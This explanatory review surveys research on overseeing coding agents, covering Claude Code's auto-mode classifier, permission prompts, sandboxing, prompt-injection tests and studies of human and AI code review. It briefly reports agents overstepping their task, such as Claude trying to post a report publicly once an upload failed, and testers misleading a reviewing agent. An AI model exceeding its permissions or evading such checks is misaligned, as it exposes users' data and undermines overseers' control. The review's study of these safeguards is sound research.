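In this experiment, human review added little to auto mode, which caught nearly everything the testers caught. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, the testers stopped 6. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

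Testers also did worse in longer sessions, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation, a decline in attention after many similar and mostly harmless requests, could explain the drop. But each tester got only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

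Habituation also doesn't explain why the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared, because none of their own work was at risk and a paid tester could reasonably assume that a study wouldn't let them destroy anything important. People would probably catch more dangerous commands on their own projects, though the study doesn't show how many more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make them more careful.

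The study compares auto mode with people responding to permission prompts as they ordinarily do. Anthropic reports no group told to examine each command, so the study doesn't show how auto mode compares with careful review. Anthropic made more modest claims in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The version described there missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. These cases were probably harder than the ones in the tester study, because the main difficulty was judging what the user had agreed to rather than whether a command was dangerous.

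False alarms matter too, because a check that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. In the same earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff. The article on the tester study gives no false-alarm rate for either the people or auto mode.

People did much better in a study with a different kind of prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

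Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused, so the gap between 59.6% and 13.6% shouldn't be attributed to a difference in attention alone. But the result does suggest that the prompts are a large part of the reason for people's poor record with commands.

Fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants stricter. A second group decided on only ten actions, because a model had already approved the other eight, and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

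### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real Claude Code use in May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how much harm actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on). Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or higher for harm and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

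This comparison doesn't rely on a made-up environment, but users chose their own mode and may have picked different modes for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. At the published rates, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would look much safer among flagged sessions without being safer overall. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the rates for all sessions.

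Many users have written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt in manual mode, while auto mode ignores the broadest of them. The manual sessions may also have done worse partly because nobody reviewed the commands these rules allowed.

The two comparisons make it quite likely that auto mode is safer than permission prompts as most people use them. They are much weaker evidence that it is safer than a developer who reads every command, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

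### What auto mode is like to use

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan and presented it as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already chosen another default. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a user or administrator has chosen otherwise.

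The developer with the failing test would now see the agent work mostly without stopping. It reads and edits project files freely, since version control lets people review and undo those edits. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges most other actions, such as shell commands. It looks at what the user has asked for and what the agent is about to do.

Anthropic publishes a long list of actions the classifier blocks by default, including irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, sending sensitive data to outside services, deploying to production and changing shared infrastructure. The classifier also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, so approving finished changes remains a separate decision. It normally allows the agent to install software that the project already lists and to push to the project's own repository.

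Work usually continues after a block. The agent receives a reason and looks for another way, while the user gets a notice and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

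Users can also set limits in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen. To permit a blocked action, the user has to name it, because general encouragement doesn't count as approval.

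Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Users then have fewer chances to clear up vague requests, so the wording of the task matters more. In an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found more misses on deliberately ambiguous tasks than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later found the same weakness in the automatic checks of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. When they added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change, for example only the user's own files in one part of the project, the checks missed far fewer forbidden actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with these limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action.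 However, the researchers wrote the statements from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user may not think of the right limit beforehand.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Some developers would rather limit what an agent can do than rely on anyone's judgement of what it should do. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

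Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test this kind of attack. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks off, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he relies on it.

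Limits don't depend on anyone recognising a bad command. An agent in a properly configured sandbox without network access can't send a password to a stranger, even if the agent proposes the command, the classifier passes it and a tired developer approves it. Limits also reduce the number of actions that need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works inside OpenAI, which sells Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

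The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. OpenAI's Auto-review, an optional setting similar to auto mode, sent them to a separate reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

But sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new ability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues warn that when restrictions frustrate people, they switch to full access or write exceptions so broad that the limits no longer protect anything. A sandbox also doesn't prevent unwanted changes to files the agent is allowed to edit, so an agent with access to a project can still delete the wrong file in it.

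Limits and automatic checks are therefore more useful together than either is alone. Auto-review already combines them by checking only the actions that would leave the sandbox, and Anthropic describes a sandbox as extra protection for auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

Developers seem comfortable with this arrangement. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and some interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts there. That is reasonable as long as the isolation holds. Choosing what an agent can reach is more like approving a plan than approving a command, because the person can decide before the work starts and has time to consider what could happen if the agent makes a mistake.

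## How closely do people review code that an agent wrote?

A sandbox can keep a coding agent from leaking a password, but it doesn't check whether the agent's code is any good. On many projects, the person who reviews the pull request does that. GitHub records who commented on a change to a public project, who approved it and when it was merged. Researchers have used these records to study how people treat agents' code, but the records don't show how long anyone spent reading it.

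### The dataset behind much of the research

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents in 116,211 public repositories, up to 1 August 2025. The agents are Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests for which AIDev also includes comments and reviews. These come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks).

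Codex produced 21,799 (65%) of the pull requests in the subset and Claude Code only 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025 (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025), so an average over the subset mostly describes how people handled one agent's pull requests in its first eleven weeks. Agents have improved a lot since then, and companies may review private code differently.

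Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started them. This difference can determine whether a researcher counts the developer who started the agent as the author or as a reviewer.

### Most agent pull requests got no response

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 20,621 of 33,596 agent pull requests (61%). Only AI agents commented on another 23%, and a person took part in the remaining 16%.

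"No recorded review" means nobody left a comment, so a silent approval counts as no review. Duma and colleagues probably also left out comments attached to particular lines of code, because their total of 39,122 comments is exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, which stores 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 line comments separately. The omission hardly changes the main result. Russo counted reviews as well as comments and found that 39.7% of the same pull requests drew a response from any account other than the author's, which leaves about 60% without one.

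Someone may have read a pull request even if nobody responded to it. Of the agent pull requests that people or bots merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of being opened. A developer could easily merge one that fast if they had already read the diff in Codex's own window, or if they hadn't looked at it at all.

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) added human-written pull requests from the same period and most of the same repositories. They looked for a comment or review by a person using a different account from the one that opened the request.

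| Who opened the merged pull request | Number | No response from another person |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| A developer's account, with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| A developer's account, with no known agent | 140,042 | 19.8% |

The difference between 1.7% and 79.0% may reflect whose account opens the pull request more than how carefully people review it. If a developer asks Copilot for a change and comments on the result, the developer counts as another person. If the same developer uses Codex, the pull request comes from the developer's own account, so the comment doesn't count. Some Codex users may also correct the agent in its own window, which GitHub doesn't record. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a similar difference by manually inspecting 364 merged agent pull requests. People visibly gave feedback or added their own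 changes in 59.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 3.0% of Cursor's.

The account problem doesn't affect the comparison between 79.0% and 19.8%, since developers opened both kinds of request themselves. Most requests written without a known agent got a response from a second person, while most agent-assisted requests got none. Developers with no earlier code in the project got responses least often, with none on 87% of their merged agent-assisted requests. Gao and colleagues suggest that these developers may have picked easy tasks. Some may also have been established contributors using a second username, which the researchers didn't check for.

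### Agent and human code in the same repositories

Pooled figures like these can mislead if agents work mostly in projects that review very little, so Duma and colleagues also compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories. They used AIDev's sample of human pull requests, after removing 1,044 that turned out to be agents' work.

| Who commented | Agent pull requests (9,616) | Human pull requests (5,574) |
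|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only agents | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

A person took part in 2,896 of the agent pull requests (30.1%) and 1,718 of the human ones (30.8%), which is nearly the same rate. The share of agent pull requests without any recorded review is 29% in this comparison, 61% in the whole subset, and 74% in the repositories that the comparison leaves out. The 61% figure is therefore largely due to projects that had no human code to compare with.

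Reviews by people alone were about three times as common on human-written code as on agent-written code. This doesn't necessarily mean that people left more of the work on agent-written code to AI reviewers. Duma and colleagues don't mention removing comments by the agent that wrote the code. If they kept these comments, a pull request reviewed only by people would have been counted under "people and agents" if the agent replied to its reviewer.

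The content of people's comments on agent and human code differed more clearly. About 26% of human comments on agent code were steering comments, which tell an agent what to do next without assessing the code, compared with under 2% on human code. The researchers identified steering comments using rules that matched an agent's name together with a command such as "fix" or "rebase". A manual check of 800 comments agreed with their classification 96.5% of the time. But they classified every comment that was neither steering nor a message to automated tools as "human review", including "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

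That category works out to 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. These figures probably overstate the gap, because some steering comments depend on careful reading. For example, someone who tells an agent to fix a crash on empty input has found a fault. If every steering comment is counted as an assessment, the rates are 0.60 and 0.75, so agent code still drew about 20% fewer of these comments per pull request. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could explain some of the difference.

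Researchers who mined 212,297 pull requests by 12 agents found that people merged 73.9% of them without modification, and that the median time to a reaction was 0.2 hours, or about 12 minutes. They describe this as rapid but passive integration. But people may have left some changes unmodified because the code was already correct, and the figures don't distinguish those changes from ones nobody checked.

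Agent code can also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. Agent code could still get fewer reviews overall, because a count of conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed. More rounds also don't prove that people read the code more closely, since the code may have had more faults or the agent may have misunderstood the first request for a correction.

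### Do reviewers approve more as they gain experience?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They put each person's reviews in chronological order, 11,429 in all, and divided the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' code at that point.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
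|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The other reviews left comments without a verdict. Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, and inline comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because the halves average out the extremes. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

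The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. GitHub's data include this waiting time but not the time spent reading, so the increase doesn't show that people read for longer. A reviewer might leave a request overnight and then approve it in two minutes.

### Earned trust, workload or habituation?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents' code deserves more trust. They may have approved some pull requests to clear a backlog. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many harmless changes, as Anthropic's testers may have done with permission prompts.

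Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation, because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that greater trust alone would have led reviewers to approve more often but still inspect the code as thoroughly as before. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed commented about as much as before.

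But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely people inspect code. Like refusals of permission prompts, it depends both on how many problems there are and on how many of them people notice. Suppose every comment points out a fault, and reviewers at first caught half the faults. The first figure of 1.01 comments then means about two faults per pull request. The later figure of 0.79 could equally mean that reviewers now catch only 39% of two faults or that they still catch half, but of 1.6 faults. Better code would also produce more approvals, so seeing both trends in the same reviewers doesn't favour habituation over better code.

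Yu and colleagues tried to rule out some other causes. The median size of the pull requests didn't fall over time, although the later changes could still have been easier or better written. Reviewers' approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (9 to 10 points among people who had reviewed more than one agent), which is evidence against the rise being caused by improvement in just one agent. All three may have improved, though, because the companies updated them during 2025.

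In a separate statistical model for each reviewer, approval was also more closely related to the number of reviews the person had done than to the date. This is weak evidence against better agents as the cause, since everyone gets a better agent on the same day. It is weak because each person's review count rises with the date, and the median reviewer had done only 17 reviews, so the models had little data for separating the two effects. Experience can also give reviewers good reason to trust an agent more. A reviewer who has learned which tasks an agent handles well, and gives it only those, will see better code even if the agent never changes.

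The approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the rate for people's pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. So reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But if developers were giving their easy tasks to agents, people would have been left with harder work, and that alone would have raised the agents' rate and lowered people's.

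The evidence that workload is responsible is thin. Waiting times grew, but approvals were not reliably more common after a long wait, and AIDev doesn't record how many other tasks a reviewer had. Developers do believe this explanation. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* used language models to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, and its researchers then built a causal model from those claims by hand. In the model, a heavier load makes reviewers read less deeply and reduces their motivation. Polished-looking code makes them less wary. Shallow reading then leaves them with less understanding of the code, which makes the next review harder. These are developers' opinions, and the researchers present the model as a set of claims to test. Still, it suggests that workload and habituation may reinforce each other, so it may be a mistake to look for a single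 cause.

A measure of code quality would help distinguish between the possible explanations, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have one. If trust was earned, no more faults should reach the main code than before, even if people read less. If people were overloaded, more faults should get through when many requests are waiting. If they were habituated, more should get through after a long run of approvals, even on a quiet day. Researchers could count later reverts and bug fixes, or have experts examine early and late approvals without knowing which were which. In the study of permission prompts, the researchers planted the dangerous commands themselves, so they could measure what people missed. AIDev has no planted faults, so its records show that experienced reviewers approved more and commented less, but not whether they missed more.

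### Why the results conflict

*3100 Opinions* also contains a newer analysis of pull requests from 2,860 GitHub repositories, up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written pull requests, which held steady at roughly 14%. The median time to merge an agent pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two to three hours.

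The researchers describe this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but both results can be true. Yu and colleagues studied what people did during a review, while the newer analysis measures whether anyone reviewed at all. A project could start sending every agent pull request to a reviewer who then reads each one less closely. The periods also barely overlap, because the AIDev data ends in the summer of 2025, when the decline in unreviewed merges had only begun.

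Other conflicts come from how "reviewer" is defined. The table shows the newer analysis's figures for merged pull requests in the average project over the whole period.

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
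| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

How much independent review agent code gets depends on whether the agent counts as an author or a tool. If it is the author, the person who started it counts as an independent reviewer, and adding up the rows gives independent review for 65.5% of agent pull requests and 48.0% of human ones. If it is a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the agent figure drops to 25.4%, about half the human one. GitHub takes the stricter view and doesn't count the requester's approval of Copilot's work. That seems right when the purpose of review is to spread knowledge of the code, since only one person has seen it. It is less clearly right when the purpose is to find faults, because someone who asked for a change but didn't write it may well read it with fresh eyes.

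The choice of repositories matters at least as much. Russo estimated how far the response to a pull request depends on where it lands, using the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where τ² is the variance between repositories and σ² the variance among pull requests in the same repository. A value of 0 would mean that knowing the repository doesn't help to predict the outcome, and a value near 1 that it tells you almost everything. For whether an agent pull request draws any review or comment, the ICC was 0.78, even after Russo adjusted for the change's size, the agent and the project's popularity. Two studies that set different minimum numbers of stars or pull requests can therefore easily get different answers without either making a mistake.

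Busy repositories also dominate any figure that pools all pull requests. In the newer analysis, the median project merged almost no agent pull requests without human review in any month, even when the pooled rate was over 50%, so a minority of projects must have merged a great many. Projects also seem to choose what to check. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without human review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

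Review rates also vary by agent. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026 and found that the share with a human reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor. Overall, 44% had no human reviewer, compared with 12% in the larger analysis for February. The sample is too small, and was chosen too differently, to show that review has declined again, but it is a reason not to treat the earlier improvement as settled.

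### What developers say, and whose approval it is

Surveys can reach people who work on private code, and about half of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey worked with proprietary or confidential code. Of the respondents, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, and 56% said they inspect diffs. Only 21% rely on another developer to review the code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. People may overstate how careful they are, so the 52% is more likely to be too high than too low.

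Even a complete set of approvals can be hard to interpret, because platform logs record which account acted, not who made the decision. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an agent or other automated account recorded as the approver in only 54 merged pull requests (0.24%). In 33 of these, a person had finished reviewing before a bot merged the code. An agent's decision can also be recorded under a person's name.

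*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines code approvals at Bashi AI, a financial software start-up where Manji leads the engineering team. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding those by an automated updating tool, had an approval from an account other than the code author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

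Two engineers also reviewed code there. Manji asked them how much they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line in agents' pull requests. One answered 4 out of 5, and the other answered 3, explaining, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

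## Does an AI reviewer help human reviewers or replace them?

An AI reviewer can cover the parts of a diff that a person skips, but it can also lead the person to skip more. Records from open-source projects show that AI reviewers raise different points from human reviewers, and that developers adopt a minority of the AI's suggestions. Those records provide much less evidence about whether people read code less carefully after an AI has reviewed it, so answering that question takes an experiment.

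### Four ways to share a review

In the most familiar arrangement, an AI reviewer comments on a pull request and a person decides what to do about the comments. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August. Of these, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which sells an AI reviewer, and Newman did the research as an intern there.

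The AI can also draft a review that only the human reviewer sees. In *Human in the Middle*, Andrews explains how to set this up on GitHub, which lets reviewers keep comments in a "pending review" until they submit it. An agent that logs in with the reviewer's access token can write into that pending review, so its comments appear in the reviewer's browser as the reviewer's own draft. The reviewer edits, deletes and adds comments, can ask the agent to check the edited version for anything missed, and then publishes the review under their own name. Andrews runs Tag1, a web development company that sells AI services, and the how-to guide includes no measurements.

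Signing a draft makes one person answerable for every comment, but it doesn't prove that they read the code. The safeguard against the agent submitting the review itself is also rather weak. The agent has the reviewer's access rights, and Andrews's example relies on a line in the prompt telling it not to submit.

A person and an AI can also review the same change separately and compare notes afterwards. Or the AI can review alone. Newman and colleagues mention a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the author revises the code until the AI has no more comments, and a named person then decides whether the change also needs a human reviewer. (Whether an AI's approval should ever be enough for a merge is a separate question.)

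Developers mix these arrangements. Of the 996 people who told Newman and colleagues how they use AI for review, 46% had it generate comments and posted only some of them, 39% edited the comments before posting, and 23% let it post them automatically. The most common use, at 79%, was to understand the pull request and guide their own review, which involved no posting.

### What people notice that agents miss

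*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* compares what human and AI reviewers write. It covers 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Agents started 56% of these conversations. A language model sorted each opening comment into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird used at Microsoft.

Over 95% of the agents' comments either proposed an improvement to the code or reported a defect. About half of people's comments proposed improvements too, but people also asked why the author had made a change, discussed tests, and passed on knowledge about the project, such as which existing file to copy a setup from. When agents reviewed human-written code, 88% of their comments named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31% of people's. At least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended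 after the first comment.

People and agents also tend to find different problems in the same work. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements people had suggested, but it raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at the files that set out how coding agents should behave in a project. In 109 of the 139 cases (78%) where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person caught something the AI had missed. People's advantage was mostly in judgements such as whether something was missing or out of date, while the AI paid more attention to formatting.

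In the same paper, three coding agents reviewed 446 pull requests with access to the full repositories, and together they raised only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Instruction files are probably an especially hard case, because no test can show that a rule is unnecessary. The comparison also uses people's comments as the standard, so it can't show what those people missed. Still, the small overlap is a decent argument for using both kinds of reviewer rather than replacing one with the other.

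In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some of the developers they interviewed said that AI deals with the small problems, which frees them to focus on these concerns. Others had made the shift because they no longer had time to review every line.

In the *Human-AI Synergy* data, agent-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Human-written code averaged 1.76 comments per conversation, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request, and said it couldn't create one only after the reviewer pressed it. Extra rounds like these take up the reviewer's time without improving the code.

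### Whose suggestions end up in the code?

Reviewers on GitHub can attach replacement code to a comment, and the pull request's author can accept it with a click. *Human-AI Synergy* counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change to the same line moved the code closer to the suggested version and the pull request was merged with that change intact. The table's counts of adopted and unadopted suggestions were calculated from the published rates.

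| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Adopted (approximate) | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Not adopted (approximate) | 11,200 | 73,400 |
| Average change in lines of code per adopted suggestion | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Average change in complexity per adopted suggestion | −0.06 | +0.04 |

Agents' suggestions led to about as many adopted changes as people's did, but someone had to deal with or ignore five unadopted suggestions for each adopted one.

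Suggestions that developers didn't adopt could still be useful. The researchers examined 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, and in another 16.4% it was unnecessary or the author had already dealt with the problem. But in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment had probably identified a real problem. Adoption rates therefore measure the quality of the proposed code better than they measure the reviewer's ability to spot problems.

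Adopted suggestions have real but tiny effects on the code's size and complexity, measured as the number of separate paths through the code, which goes up with each added condition. Suggestions from people slightly reduced complexity on average, while those from agents slightly increased it. Agents' suggestions also added more code than people's, by one line for every six or seven suggestions. Some of those lines may be useful checks for bad input, and the measures don't record whether the code had fewer faults afterwards. Thousands of such additions could still make a project harder to maintain, so there is reason to check whether each one is needed.

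In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, and developers' replies to them. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

Of the rejected comments, 58.0% were invalid, mostly because the reported problem didn't exist. The rest were reasonable but clashed with what the developer wanted. For example, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a function, and the developer replied that the code was a prototype and omitted it on purpose. A human colleague might have known that or asked.

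These percentages describe only the comments that got a reply. CodeRabbit had opened 332,693 conversations in the same projects, and developers answered 9.3% of them. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, and one who finds it silly can ignore it, so the rejection rate for all comments could be much higher or much lower than 56.3%. The labelling also leaned towards rejection, because the language model that sorted the replies was told to count a reply as a rejection unless it was an acceptance or a question to a named colleague. A developer who asked CodeRabbit to explain a comment would have counted as rejecting it.

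The accepted share of comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, and this trend is more informative than the level. Among the rejections, invalid comments became less common, while clashes with the developer's intentions became more common. CodeRabbit seems to have improved faster at analyzing code than at inferring what a team is trying to do. Current versions may well be better at both.

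### Faster decisions, but what about quality?

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as *Human-AI Synergy*, studied what happened when whole projects took up AI reviewers. It covered 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects across three periods. In the first, no generative AI took part in reviews. The second began when a language model first commented on a pull request, and the third when an agent first did. An agent here is a reviewer that could also look through the project or run tools.

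They measured speed as

$$\text{review time} = \frac{\text{days from opening to decision}}{\text{thousands of changed lines}}$$

In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the number of days per thousand lines fell from 8.5 in the first period to 6.0 in the third. In projects that mostly waited for agents and then adopted them quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had switched early and heavily to simpler language-model reviewers saw no significant change.

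Dividing decision time by the size of the change can make a project look faster when its pull requests have only grown larger. A 200-line change decided in one day scores 5 days per 1,000 lines, while a 400-line change decided in one day scores 2.5. Zhong and colleagues found that reviews involving agents tended to go with larger changes, so this may explain part of the gain, though probably not all of it, since the share of very large changes stayed flat across the periods. AI review also doesn't always save time. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites research by Cihan and colleagues in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments but pull requests took longer to close.

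For quality, Zhong and colleagues counted six "review smells", which are warning signs in how a review went.

| Warning sign | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sleeping review | The decision took more than two days |
| Review buddies | One reviewer, human or AI, handled at least half of an author's pull requests |
| Large changeset | More than 500 changed lines |
| Ping-pong | More than three rounds of requested changes |
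| Missing context | An empty description, or no link to the issue behind the change |
| Lack of review | Nobody but the author took part, not even an AI |

No way of combining people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and warning signs. In the two periods with AI, at least one warning sign appeared in 69–76% of pull requests reviewed only by people and in 78–94% of those reviewed with an AI's help.

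Most of the difference comes from review buddies, the sign that an author relies on a single reviewer, which averaged 16% under human-only review and 53% when agents took part. A project that sets one AI reviewer to comment on everything will trigger this sign for every author, however good the comments are. The sign exists because relying on a single reviewer may narrow what a team notices. But Zhong and colleagues didn't count bugs, so the increase doesn't show that more bugs got through.

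The signs can also miss a real decline. A pull request counts as reviewed once an AI has commented, even if no person opened the diff. Zhong and colleagues noticed that in 75–95% of reviews that were started by agents or involved several of them, the agents took over the inspection and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case, where the agent had done most of the inspection, a person quickly accepted the change, writing "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and it was merged.

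### Does AI-only review make pull requests fail?

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and two co-authors, 2026) compares pull requests from the AIDev dataset by who had commented on the code. The table covers the 2,456 pull requests that had comments but no formal verdict.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
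| Only AI | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Mostly AI | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Equally mixed | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The 23-point gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be chance, and pull requests that were still open don't fully explain it. Without them, the merge rates are 56% and 76%.

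But an AI reviewer often comments automatically, while people choose which changes to review. A maintainer who sees a change nobody wants may close it without commenting or let it go stale, which leaves the AI's comment as the only one. The AI-only group would therefore contain many unwanted changes even if the AI's comments had no effect. It would also include changes from projects with too few maintainers, where nobody is available to comment or merge.

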